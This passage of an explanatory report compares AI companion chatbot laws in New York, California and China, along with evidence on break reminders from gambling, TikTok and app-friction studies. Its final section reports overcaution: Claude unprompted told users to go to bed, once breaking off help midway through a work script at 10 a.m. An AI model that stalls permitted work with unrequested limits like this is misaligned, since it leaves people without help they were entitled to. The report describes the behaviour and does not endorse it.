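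Legal summaries differ on who must receive the two-hour reminder. In City-Yuwa's full translation, which is the better guide, the reminder is for everyone. One sentence of the article requires a prominent message that the content comes from an AI when the provider notices signs of dependence. The next requires the two-hour reminder and mentions only continuous use. The table in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead lists the reminder among the steps a provider takes when a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, which would exclude most people who chat for two hours.

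Article 19 of the same measures requires that users be able to leave easily, for example by using an on-screen control, a voice command or a typed keyword. The provider must then stop the service promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep the user there. A companion that answers "goodbye" by pleading for five more minutes would seem to violate Article 19. New York's law and SB 243 have no equivalent rule. Claude can also close a chat on request, but only because Anthropic chose to offer this.

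| | New York | California (SB 243) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | July 15, 2026 |
| Who must get the notice | All users of AI companions | Users the operator knows are minors | All users, on the fuller reading of Article 18 |
| How often | At the start (at most once a day) and at least every three hours | At least every three hours | Each time continuous use passes another two hours |
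| What it must say | The user is not communicating with a human | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | Be mindful of the time spent |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | Injured users, through lawsuits | Government regulators |

### Which chatbots the laws cover

A companion app that remembers its users and asks about their feelings falls under all three laws. It is less clear whether the laws cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, because they are built for many purposes and some people use them for companionship.

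New York's law defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier interactions, asking emotional questions unprompted, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The text joins these three criteria with "and", so a system presumably has to meet all of them. It also exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* interprets the definition broadly, to include chatbots that merely act as companions. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the word "designed", and a provider that markets its assistant for work and study has a fair argument that the law does not apply to it.

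California's SB 243 defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do. It applies to a system with human-like responses that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. It exempts productivity tools only if people use them for nothing else. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that the law's definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. An assistant that remembers its users and chats about their break-ups seems very likely to fit it.

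Chinese regulators narrowed the scope of their rules during drafting. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, observed that the draft's definition could fit nearly every public chatbot. The final measures apply to services that provide *continuing* emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve such interaction. According to Latham & Watkins, the rules probably do not apply to foreign providers.

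That still leaves the assistant that helps with a spreadsheet and then, at midnight, with a divorce. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft China's technical standards, for deciding when a dialogue counts as emotional. It has three criteria:

- the system is actively recognising the user's emotions;
- the result affects what it writes;
- its replies follow a structured empathetic style.

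A dialogue that meets two of them would count. Under a test like this, the rules could begin to apply partway through a conversation. Suppose a woman spends 90 minutes working on a spreadsheet with a chatbot and then an hour talking to it about a divorce. She has used the chatbot for two and a half hours, but only one hour was emotional interaction, so it is unclear whether the two-hour reminder is due.

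### Penalties and enforcement

New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation, such as leaving out the notices, and can seek up to $15,000 for each day it lasts. Penalties go into a suicide prevention fund. Manatt notes that users cannot sue under this law themselves.

California's SB 243 does the reverse, allowing a person who "suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation" to sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Suppose a 16-year-old chats through the night for ten hours and the app shows none of the reminders due after three, six and nine hours. If each missing reminder is a separate violation, which the act does not make clear, the minimum award is $3,000. But she first has to show that the missing reminders injured her, and the company would argue that she would have dismissed them. A missing suicide protocol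 would usually be easier to connect to an injury than a missing break reminder.

The Chinese fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which Latham & Watkins convert to about $1,500 to $15,000. The top of that range is about one day's penalty in New York. If a violation endangers people's life or health and causes actual harm, the fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. Regulators can also go further than fines by suspending new registrations or ordering a provider to stop offering the service. App stores must check a companion app's safety assessment before listing it. According to Singer and Sheehan, the main difference between the two countries is that American states rely on the threat of lawsuits, while China relies on technical requirements and central supervision.

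No regulator or court appears to have penalised a company over a missing reminder yet. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 did so under consumer protection laws, claiming that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). There may be no cases because the laws are new, as New York's has been in force for 13 months and California's for 11. Compliance may also be easy, since a pop-up costs an operator almost nothing.

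Violations would be hard for outsiders to spot in any case. New York's law does not require operators to report anything. SB 243 requires annual reports from July 2027, but they cover only crisis referrals and suicide protocols, so they won't include how many reminders operators issued or how many users stopped after one. China requires providers to complete a safety assessment, which must cover how long people use the service, before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Providers submit these reports to provincial regulators, not to the public.

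### When does an interaction end?

Operators that must give a notice every three hours need to know when to start counting. Before New York's law took effect, the law firm Davis Polk noted in *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* (2025) that the law gives operators no test for telling where one interaction ends and the next begins. California's act refers to "continuing" interactions and China's Article 18 to continuous use, but neither defines the term.

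New York's law requires an operator to give the opening notice only once a day, however many interactions the user starts. That limit would be pointless if an interaction always lasted all day, so the legislature presumably expected a gap in use to end one, though the gap could be ten minutes or four hours.

Suppose a teenager chats for three hours out of four, from 16:00 to 17:00, from 17:30 to 18:30, and from 19:00 to 20:00. The table shows when she would get her first reminder under four ways of counting the time.

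| Clock | What it measures | First reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling window, as reported for ChatGPT for Teens | 90 minutes of chatting within the last three hours | 18:00 |
| Three hours, resetting at each gap | Time since the current chat began | Never |
| Three hours, ignoring gaps | Time since the first chat began | 19:00 |
| Three hours of chatting | Minutes of chatting, added together | 20:00 |

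At 18:00, the rolling window contains all 60 minutes of the first chat and 30 minutes of the second. The resetting clock never gets past 60 minutes, because it returns to zero at 17:30 and again at 19:00. The clock that ignores gaps starts at 16:00 and reaches three hours at 19:00, when she returns for the third chat. The clock that adds up chat minutes reaches three hours at 20:00, when she is leaving anyway.

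An operator could defend any of the three-hour clocks as a reading of "continuing". The result for the resetting clock depends on how long a gap must be to reset it. With a 30-minute cutoff, the teenager has three sessions and sees no reminder. With a one-hour cutoff, she has one long session and sees the reminder at 19:00. A two-hour limit like China's is also ambiguous. She would get her first reminder at 18:00 if the clock keeps running through gaps, at 18:30 if it counts only minutes of use, and not at all if it resets at each gap.

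The best clock depends on what the reminder is for. If the aim is to get people to take breaks, the resetting clock makes some sense, since this teenager has already taken two. If the aim is to interrupt a growing attachment, as Bores argued, half an hour away for dinner probably changes little, and a clock that ignores short gaps is better. None of the four clocks fits the concern that safeguards weaken in long conversations well, because that depends on how much text has built up in a chat, and a fast typist can produce more in 40 minutes than a slow one does in three hours. A limit based on the amount of text would track that risk more closely.

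The rolling window is the strictest of the four for heavy use, but it can miss short chats spread over a day. Someone who chats for the first 29 minutes of every hour never exceeds 87 minutes in any three-hour period. After 12 hours, he has chatted for almost six hours without seeing a reminder. A clock that ignored the gaps would have shown him a notice every three hours. A daily total like Claude's, set to two hours, would have reached its limit four minutes into the fifth chat. A provider that uses the 90-minute rule could therefore, on one reading of "continuing", fail to show a notice that New York or California requires.

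Many companion apps offer more than one character, so when the three-hour notice is due depends on whether the app or each character counts as the companion. Suppose a user spends two hours with one character and then two with another. The notice is due an hour into the second conversation if the companion is the app, but isn't due at all if each character is a separate companion. New York's law defines an AI companion as a "system", which fits the app somewhat better, but the question is unsettled.

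A cautious operator can avoid most of these questions by starting the clock at the user's first message of the day, ignoring gaps and changes of character, and showing the notice every three hours while the person is still active. Some users would then see it more often than the law requires. The lack of a definition harms regulators and users who sue more than it harms cautious operators, because an operator that showed the teenager in the example no notice could argue that she never had a continuing interaction of three hours.

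### Stricter laws from 2027

Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine will start in 2027, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All 12 require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Some states require only one disclosure at the start, while others require repeated or permanent notices during long conversations. Most also require providers to take reasonable steps against designs that maximise engagement among minors. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to disclose that their products are not human, according to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

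The newest laws in New York and California regulate how a chatbot behaves as well as what it discloses. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that the law bars 12 categories of "unsafe" features for minors and for any user whose age the company has not checked. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The banned features include suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with emotions, flattering the user and encouraging secrecy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told ABC News that several categories are broad or undefined, which could make it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behaviour.

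S9051B also covers far more products than the 2025 law. It applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". A chatbot for research or technical help is exempt only if it can't respond on other subjects. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini discuss almost any subject, so they would seem to be covered. The three-hour notice remains in the 2025 law, which has a narrower definition, so a general assistant could be subject to New York's ban on flattering minors and still have no duty to show them the notice.

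California is replacing its break reminder. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law will impose time limits for minors and that OpenAI supported it. Eichen and Leong explain that it replaces SB 243's provisions for minors, including the three-hour reminder, with risk assessments, independent audits, parental controls and protective default settings. Operators will have to determine each user's age or apply the protections to everyone, so a 15-year-old who gives a false birth date will still be covered.

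California law may not require companion chatbots to suggest breaks to teenagers during the first half of 2027. Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, but most of its new duties do not begin until July 1. In the text of the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, the amended section of the older act appears to end before the break-reminder clause, so the existing requirement would lapse in January if the amendment applies from then. Most operators will probably keep the pop-up, since removing it would take work and they will need stronger measures by the summer.

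## What reminders and short delays change in tests

A reminder is worth requiring only if some people use the chatbot differently after seeing it. A search of recent preprints found no trial of break reminders in a chatbot. A company such as OpenAI could easily run one by hiding the reminder from a random share of users and comparing how long the two groups keep chatting.

The closest evidence comes from online slot machines. For more than a decade, gambling companies have shown pop-ups to people in long sessions and recorded what each player did next.

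### A pop-up after 1,000 slot games

In 2011, an online gambling operator added a pop-up to its slot machines. It appeared after 1,000 games in a row, about an hour of play, and read "You have now played 1,000 slot games. Do you want to continue?" It stayed on the screen until the player pressed "yes" or "no", and "no" closed the game. ChatGPT's reminder has no equally clear option to stop.

In a 2014 study, Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths compared long gambling sessions from before and after an operator introduced a pop-up message. Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues report the counts in *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (2021). Without the pop-up, 5 of 4,220 sessions ended at exactly 1,000 games, compared with 45 of 4,205 with it. That is a ninefold increase, but about 99 in 100 sessions still continued.

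*Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared an operator's old pop-up text with a new version that the researchers had written and the operator introduced in September 2013. The new text told players that they had played 1,000 games, that only a few people play more, that the chance of winning does not rise during a session, and that a break often helps. The pop-up's size, position and buttons stayed the same. The researchers drew 800,000 sessions from the three months before the change and 800,000 from the three months after, though few of these reached 1,000 games.

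| Message at 1,000 games | Sessions that got that far | Ended immediately | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2014 study) | 4,220 | 5 | 0.12% |
| Plain (2014 study) | 4,205 | 45 | 1.07% |
| Plain, before September 2013 | 11,232 | 75 | 0.67% |
| Reworded, from September 2013 | 11,878 | 169 | 1.42% |

The new wording roughly doubled the share of players who stopped, which works out at one more ended session for every 130 or so long ones. (Auer and Griffiths report the last figure as 1.39%, but their counts give 1.42%.)

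Some of the doubling may be due to novelty. By 2013 the plain message was two years old, while the reworded one was new to everyone. The plain message also ended a smaller share of sessions in 2013 than in the earlier study, perhaps because players had become used to it, although the two samples may differ in other ways. Auer and Griffiths credit the new content, but acknowledge they can't tell which sentence mattered or whether the message worked better simply because it was longer. They also did not assign players to messages at random, and many players probably saw both.

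Both studies count only the sessions that ended at exactly 1,000 games. This makes the cause fairly certain, because far fewer sessions ended just before or after that point, and their number showed no similar jump. But the count misses players who think about the message and stop ten minutes later, and it includes players who close the game and soon log back in.

Most players who stopped at a message in one session ignored it in at least one other. This was true of 59 of the 71 people who stopped at the plain message and 98 of the 139 who stopped at the reworded one.

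### A medium effect that stops one player in a hundred

The pooled evidence looks much better than these counts. Bjørseth and colleagues combined 18 papers on gambling pop-ups and expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect. They found an effect of about 0.51 on behaviour, such as the amount bet or the number of games played, and 0.41 on thinking, such as false beliefs about the odds or memory of the message.

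Part of the gap comes from how researchers convert a yes-or-no outcome to this scale. One common method, which Auer and Griffiths used in 2015, divides the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 1.81. In the 2014 study, the odds of stopping rose from 5 in 4,215 to 45 in 4,160, a ratio of about 9.1. The logarithm of 9.1 is 2.2, and dividing by 1.81 gives 1.2, a very large effect by the usual convention. Bjørseth and colleagues list this study among the five with effects above 1.00, yet the pop-up ended fewer than one extra session in a hundred. The formula measures relative change, which can be very large when almost nobody stops without a reminder. The share of people who stop is more useful to a company or legislator choosing a reminder.

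Most of the pooled studies also took place in laboratories, often with students playing simulated machines. Of the 21 behavioural comparisons, 17 came from laboratories and four from real settings. The average effect did not differ significantly between the two groups, but with only four comparisons from real settings, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Only the two field studies above followed gamblers spending their own money in their usual setting. Griffiths, who co-wrote both field studies and the meta-analysis, discloses consulting work for gambling companies. This is less of a concern because the field counts do not make pop-ups look powerful.

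Other work is less favourable. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reviewed nine studies of generic pop-ups and found mixed evidence. Several studies found no benefit, and one linked negative and self-evaluative messages to more gambling. In a randomised trial with online gamblers, *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions* (Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues, 2021) found that messages had a limited effect compared with blank pop-ups.

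A blank pop-up is a demanding comparison for one with a message, because both interrupt play. *Effects of Prevention Messages for Electronic Gambling Machines on Behaviors and Cognitions*, the plan for a later trial, reports that a forced pause has sometimes reduced gambling as much as a pause with a message. If so, the interruption itself causes some of the reduction, and a chatbot pop-up would have less of this effect because it interrupts very little.

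### Wording, timing and repetition

The most effective messages in the meta-analysis were about the player's own behaviour, such as a notice that they had reached a limit they had set. Messages with no effect tended to state general facts about the game. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes one of the successful experiments, in which 59 students set themselves a spending limit on a simulated slot machine. About 90% of those who saw a reminder on reaching the limit kept to it, compared with 43% of those who saw no reminder.

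Here the reminder supported a decision the player had already made. Claude's optional reminder does the same, because it appears at a daily total the user has chosen. New York's notice gives everybody the same general fact, so it resembles the weaker messages. Gamblers largely ignore generic slogans on signs. *Designing Improved Safer Gambling Messages for Race and Sports Betting* adds that a message can backfire when it reaches the wrong group.

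There is little evidence on how long to wait before the first message. In one study that Auer and Griffiths summarise, a message after 60 minutes shortened play more than messages after 15, 30 or 45 minutes. Another found no difference between 30 and 60 minutes in whether players read the message or chose to stop. The two-hour and three-hour intervals in the Chinese and American laws are longer than any of these.

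A warning's effect may depend more on what is happening when it appears than on how many minutes have passed. The 2024 review of harm-minimisation tools describes an experiment in which gamblers warned while winning made the fewest spins, while those warned while losing did not cut back. Winning players can keep their gains by stopping, but losing players may want to win their money back.

Office workers also object to badly timed prompts. *FocusBuddy* (2026) tested a water bottle with a virtual pet that prompts people to take care of themselves at their desks. Eight of the 20 participants complained about the timing of the prompts, not the prompts themselves, when they were interrupted while concentrating, for example during a presentation or a few minutes into a meeting. Many wanted a way to postpone the prompts. Skipping one made the pet look sad, and one participant felt penalized for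 a ten-minute delay. In *Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026), nine of 16 participants ranked a plain break reminder last among four kinds of break for long-term use, and some found it easy to ignore.

A timer alone can't detect whether a chatbot user is halfway through rewriting a job application or has just finished. The chatbot's software could use the text of the conversation to hold the reminder until a task seems complete. This is harder with companion chatbots, since a conversation about somebody's day has no obvious end.

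Any message, however well written or timed, is subject to habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. A person reads a pop-up the first time, but after a few more appearances they know what it says and where the button is, and can close it without reading. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer warnings, cites a study in which people's attention to a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar decline in brain scans, with weaker neural responses when the same warning returns.

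*The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* concludes that a well-designed warning can keep some of its effect despite habituation. In the study, fraud warnings in a simulated mobile payment made people respond more slowly, which suggests that they were acting less automatically. But the evidence comes from laboratory sessions, not months of daily use.

Habituation is a weakness of laws that require the same notice at fixed intervals, because the heaviest users see it most. If the notice appears every three hours, somebody who talks to an AI companion for nine hours a day could get three a day, or more than a thousand a year. The three-hour gap may slow habituation, and operators can vary the wording and appearance as long as the notice contains what the law requires. Bjørseth and colleagues call for research on habituation to gambling pop-ups. Only two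 of the studies they pooled followed participants beyond the first session, and those follow-ups lasted one or two weeks.

### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In March 2023, TikTok gave users under 18 a soft default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they can bypass or turn off when they reach it. TikTok tested the limit's effect on total daily use, but the result became public only through a faulty redaction. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in October 2024 and blacked out the complaint's quotations from internal documents, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could copy and paste the hidden text. A judge then sealed the complaint.

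In TikTok's experiment, the prompt reduced teenagers' average use by 1.4%, from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to the Associated Press's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. An average can hide a larger effect on a few people, and this one would fall by the same amount if one teenager in 20 stopped half an hour earlier and the other 19 ignored the prompt. The published accounts give no sample size or margin of error, so the true effect could also be zero.

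The complaint alleges that TikTok judged the feature by three measures, none of which was time saved. One was whether press coverage of the feature made the public trust TikTok more. The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, and that an executive approved the feature on condition that it barely affected the company's core metrics. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) quotes a project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." It also reports that an executive thought TikTok's "break" videos, which encourage people to stop scrolling, made a good talking point with policymakers but were "not altogether effective".

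TikTok replied that the complaint cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context. Plaintiffs do choose the most damaging lines, so the quotes may exaggerate how little the company cared. The 1.5-minute figure is harder to dismiss because it comes from TikTok's own test. But if the complaint is right, TikTok would have redesigned the prompt had it worked well. A prompt designed by people trying to reduce use might have a larger effect.

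### Pausing before an app opens

The app *one sec* works before a session begins. When a user taps an app they have chosen to restrict, such as Instagram, one sec makes them wait a few seconds and then asks whether they still want to open it. The user can continue, so this is a soft limit.

In a study of the app one sec published in 2023, Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen followed 280 users for six weeks and found that people abandoned 36% of their attempts to open a restricted app. By the sixth week, they were trying to open these apps 37% less often than in the first. A second experiment, with 500 people, separated the effects of the wait, a message encouraging the person to think, and a button for backing out. The button had the largest effect and the wait also helped, but the message did not.

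These results are far better than those for gambling pop-ups, but these users had installed one sec because they wanted to use their phones less. The six-week study had no group without the app, so some of them might have cut back anyway. Riedel also developed the app. The second experiment is better evidence about which part works. It suggests that an easy way to back out matters more than a reason to do so, which counts against reminders that depend on their wording.

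The slot-machine pop-up also had a stop button, but nearly everyone chose to continue. The difference is most likely due to when the choice appears. People often open Instagram out of habit, and a delay of a few seconds is enough for them to notice. Someone who has spent an hour playing a slot machine or talking with an AI companion is already absorbed in it. A short delay when a chatbot opens might therefore prevent more unplanned use than a pop-up after 90 minutes, although it would also annoy people who opened the app for a good reason.

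### Friction and warnings inside a chatbot

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, added friction to every exchange with a chatbot. The aim was to make people think more for themselves, not to make them stop. Each of 24 participants wrote eight texts of 50 to 80 words on subjects such as nuclear power. They wrote one with an ordinary chatbot, one with no AI and six with a different friction each time. After each text, they rated their workload and how strongly they felt the writing was their own. The researchers later tested how much of the writing participants remembered.

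| Friction | What it did | Rise in sense of ownership, on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | The chatbot replied only with questions | 2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Prompts needed at least 20 words, and replies were about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| Less is More | Replies were one sentence long | 1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | The reply was visible for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 |
| User Echo | The user drafted an answer before the chatbot replied | 1.04 |
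| Hold Reveal | The reply was visible only while the user held down four keys | 1.00 |

All six frictions raised ownership scores above the ordinary chatbot's 2.00. Five also improved recall. Participants remembered 38% of what they had written with the ordinary chatbot, and Elenchus raised this the most, by 40 percentage points. But all six frictions also made the work feel harder and take longer. An average text took just over three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about six and a half with Think Multiplier. Writing with each friction took longer, on average, than writing without AI.

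Participants complained most when the effort seemed pointless. One objected to having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". Another called it a waste of time to lose sight of a reply before finishing it, and a third could not scroll while holding down the four keys. A participant who already knew what to argue found Elenchus's questions frustrating because facts would have been more useful. Some people got around the rules. One padded short prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts.

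Friction can also make a conversation longer. When replies were limited to one sentence, participants sent an average of six messages, compared with two for the ordinary chatbot, because they had to ask for each piece separately. Three other frictions also increased the number of messages, but the two that restricted access to the reply did not. One participant said of Timer Lockout, "I just wrote it myself". So a provider that wants shorter sessions would do better to restrict access to the chatbot's answers than to shorten them, though users would probably dislike the restriction.

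The study can't show whether friction makes people leave, because participants had to finish every text. They also used each version for only a few minutes. Chen and Gero considered making people wait much longer for a reply but decided against it because the wait seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and might feel like a punishment.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested notices in everyday use. Its browser extension has a second AI model check each reply from ChatGPT or Claude and flag problems such as flattery, overconfidence or a claim to have human feelings. The flag appears under the reply, and the user can ignore it. The 45 participants, who all reported using chatbots for at least an hour a day, used the extension for two weeks. It checked replies in both weeks but showed flags only in the second.

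Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of the risks, but the researchers found no clear change in behaviour. Use did not fall either, with the extension logging 3,171 replies in the first week and 3,503 in the second. The study had no control group, so other differences between the two weeks could have hidden an effect. Participants could also earn up to $40 for rating the flags, so they probably paid more attention than ordinary users would, which makes the lack of a clear change more discouraging.

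These flags concern what the chatbot wrote, not how long the user has been there, so they differ from break reminders. They also appeared often, on about 44% of replies in the second week. But they are the closest thing to a field test of dismissible notices in ordinary chatbots, and they changed people's knowledge more than their behavior, which is what a break reminder has to change.

### The dispute over "not human" reminders

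New York and California also require a notice that the companion is not human. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University, argued against relying on these notices. They think the notices may fail and may hurt some of the people they are meant to protect.

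Their first argument is that users already know they are talking to a chatbot. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the two researchers cite several studies in which people became strongly attached to chatbot companions despite understanding what they were. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), most of the users studied of Replika, a companion app, reported connections at least as strong as those with people, while remaining aware that the companion was artificial.

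People who don't use AI companions also rarely seem confused about whether they are talking to an AI. In an experiment on persuasion, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) asked participants whom they had been talking to. Among those who had seen no AI label, 98% correctly answered that it was a chatbot, and almost 30% wrongly remembered seeing a label. A notice that they are talking to an AI would therefore tell nearly everyone something they already know.

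Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that a reminder could strengthen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because they believe that, since it isn't human, it won't judge them or gossip. Confiding then deepens attachment. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) provides some evidence for this second step. It followed users over time and linked personal disclosure to greater dependence, but it also found that companionship may deepen through sustained use even when people reveal little.

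The third argument is that reminders could deepen distress. Interviewed in *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo describes a "bittersweet paradox", in which people take comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it is not a person. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) told an AI that it felt sad to be venting to it because they had no one else. A reminder at that moment would draw attention to the cause of that sadness. Campos-Castillo's most serious concern is that a user might think of suicide as a way to join the companion in its own reality, and she cites the final message of a young person who had expressed that wish. But she says it is unclear whether such ideas led to risky chatbot use or both came from other distress. Neither possibility shows that a reminder would make suicide more likely.

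The case for the notices starts from the idea that users can know what they are talking to without having it in mind. Bores, the New York lawmaker, reasoned this way and wanted to interrupt users before they became attached. *Technological folie à deux* gives a reason for doing so, since it identifies emotional relationships with chatbots as perhaps the strongest obstacle to judging their replies soberly. A user who has briefly stepped back may be less willing to accept a companion's advice to stop taking a medicine or avoid a friend. The few people who really are unsure what they are talking to may also be the ones who most need to be told.

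The two sides disagree less than it seems. If a notice does nothing but repeat what the user knows, it will do no good but also little harm. It can cause sadness or encourage confiding only by making users think about a fact they already know, and a notice that can do that might also weaken an attachment, as Bores hoped. The notice therefore can't be both useless and harmful for the same user, though it could be useless for some people and harmful for others. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction by randomly assigning companion users to see the notice, so the opinion paper is a good reason to run a trial but a weaker reason to repeal the laws.

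Such a trial should compare different messages, because the content probably matters. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. Users may not have known about that intent, whereas they already know they are talking to software. A companion could instead tell users how long they have been chatting that day. Many of them will have lost track, and the message doesn't suggest that their companion is unreal.

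Operators already have some freedom to write a kinder notice. New York's enacted law does not require a statement that the companion cannot feel human emotion, although Campos-Castillo describes it as doing so. Timing is harder to fix. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to pause reminders, and expect reminders to do less harm in conversations that are not emotionally intense. New York's three-hour schedule applies regardless of intensity, so the notice will sometimes appear just as a lonely person is explaining that they have nobody else to talk to.

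## Advice to stop that comes from the model

A chatbot can suggest stopping in its own reply. For example, if a student asks about enzymes and mentions an exam at nine the next morning, the chatbot might answer the question and then suggest leaving the rest until after breakfast. A timer shows the same pop-up to everyone who reaches its threshold, but no separate rule triggers the chatbot's suggestion. The model generates it the same way as the answer, from its training, the provider's instructions and the conversation. Unlike Claude's conversation-ending tool, the suggestion leaves the chat open.

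A timer counts minutes accurately but can't take account of a user's exam. A model works from text, and 60 messages look much the same whether the user wrote them in one night or over three mornings.

The model may not have the correct time of day either. Anthropic publishes Claude's *system prompts*, the standing instructions that its apps put at the start of every conversation. *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a slot for the current date and time, but doesn't specify whether the app updates it during a chat or which time zone it uses, and doesn't mention times on individual messages. If the app fills the slot only once, the prompt in a chat opened at 11 p.m. would still give that time when the user resumed the chat at breakfast.

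### Claude's bedtime advice

In spring 2026, many Claude users complained that it kept telling them to go to bed. The technology site Glitchwire quotes an early April Threads post whose author said Claude told them it was time to sleep at some point in every chat. Another user had only just started when Claude suggested they had "done enough for today". *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that hundreds of Reddit users had described similar messages by May 14. Claude told one of them to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Another said Claude often did this at about 8:30 in the morning and promised to pick the work up again "in the morning". *Claude AI Goes Viral for Telling Users to Stop Working* (Thairath Online, 2026) adds that Claude reminded people to drink water.

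Some users found the messages thoughtful, but others lost time to them. In a forum post from late May, *Claude suddenly telling me to go to bed* (2026), a user reported that Claude stopped helping halfway through a script to enrol devices for a warehouse and wrote "Now phone down. Sleep. Tomorrow we cook." at 10 a.m. The poster also worried that the company's helpdesk chatbots, which relied on Claude, would start doing the same to support staff.

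The press reports do not name the affected versions, but the dates narrow them down. One user wrote on X on May 11 that the advice was "never a thing before 4.6". *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) gives release dates of February 5 for Opus 4.6 and April 16 for Opus 4.7, so the early April complaints can't have been about 4.7. It is unclear how common the advice was, because Anthropic has given no rate and users are more likely to post about being told to go to bed in the morning than about an ordinary conversation.

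Sam McAllister, an Anthropic employee, called the behaviour a "bit of a character tic" in a post on X and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. Complaints continued into June, when *Claude fordert Nutzer auf, schlafen zu gehen* (2026) described users who got "good night" messages in the middle of the day.

Anthropic has since released several new models, but does not appear to have announced a fix. Its later system prompts contain no instruction against sleep advice, although Anthropic does use prompts to suppress other habits. Willison notes that the Opus 4.6 prompt told Claude to avoid words such as "genuinely" and "honestly", and that Anthropic dropped this line for 4.7. Anthropic restored it in the prompts for Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls the line a "hot fix" for something that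 was hard to train out or that Anthropic noticed too late. Anthropic may have trained the sleep advice out of newer models, or may consider it too minor for a hot fix. Even if newer models no longer give the advice, it could return in a later one, as the verbal habit did.

### Why Claude may have done it

Training is the most likely source of this advice, though nobody outside Anthropic has tested this. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude was probably repeating phrases that people use in similar situations, having learned from thousands of books that humans sleep at night. This explains the wording, but not why Claude in particular became known for bedtime advice, since other companies' models learn from similar books. The later stages of training differ more between companies. Anthropic rewards Claude during training for appropriate replies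 on sensitive subjects, based on people's preferences and its own view of Claude's ideal character. A model rewarded for showing care could start showing it where nobody needs it. McAllister's reference to "future models" also points to training. Anthropic can edit a system prompt at any time, so if it has to wait for new models, it probably thinks the cause is in the model itself.

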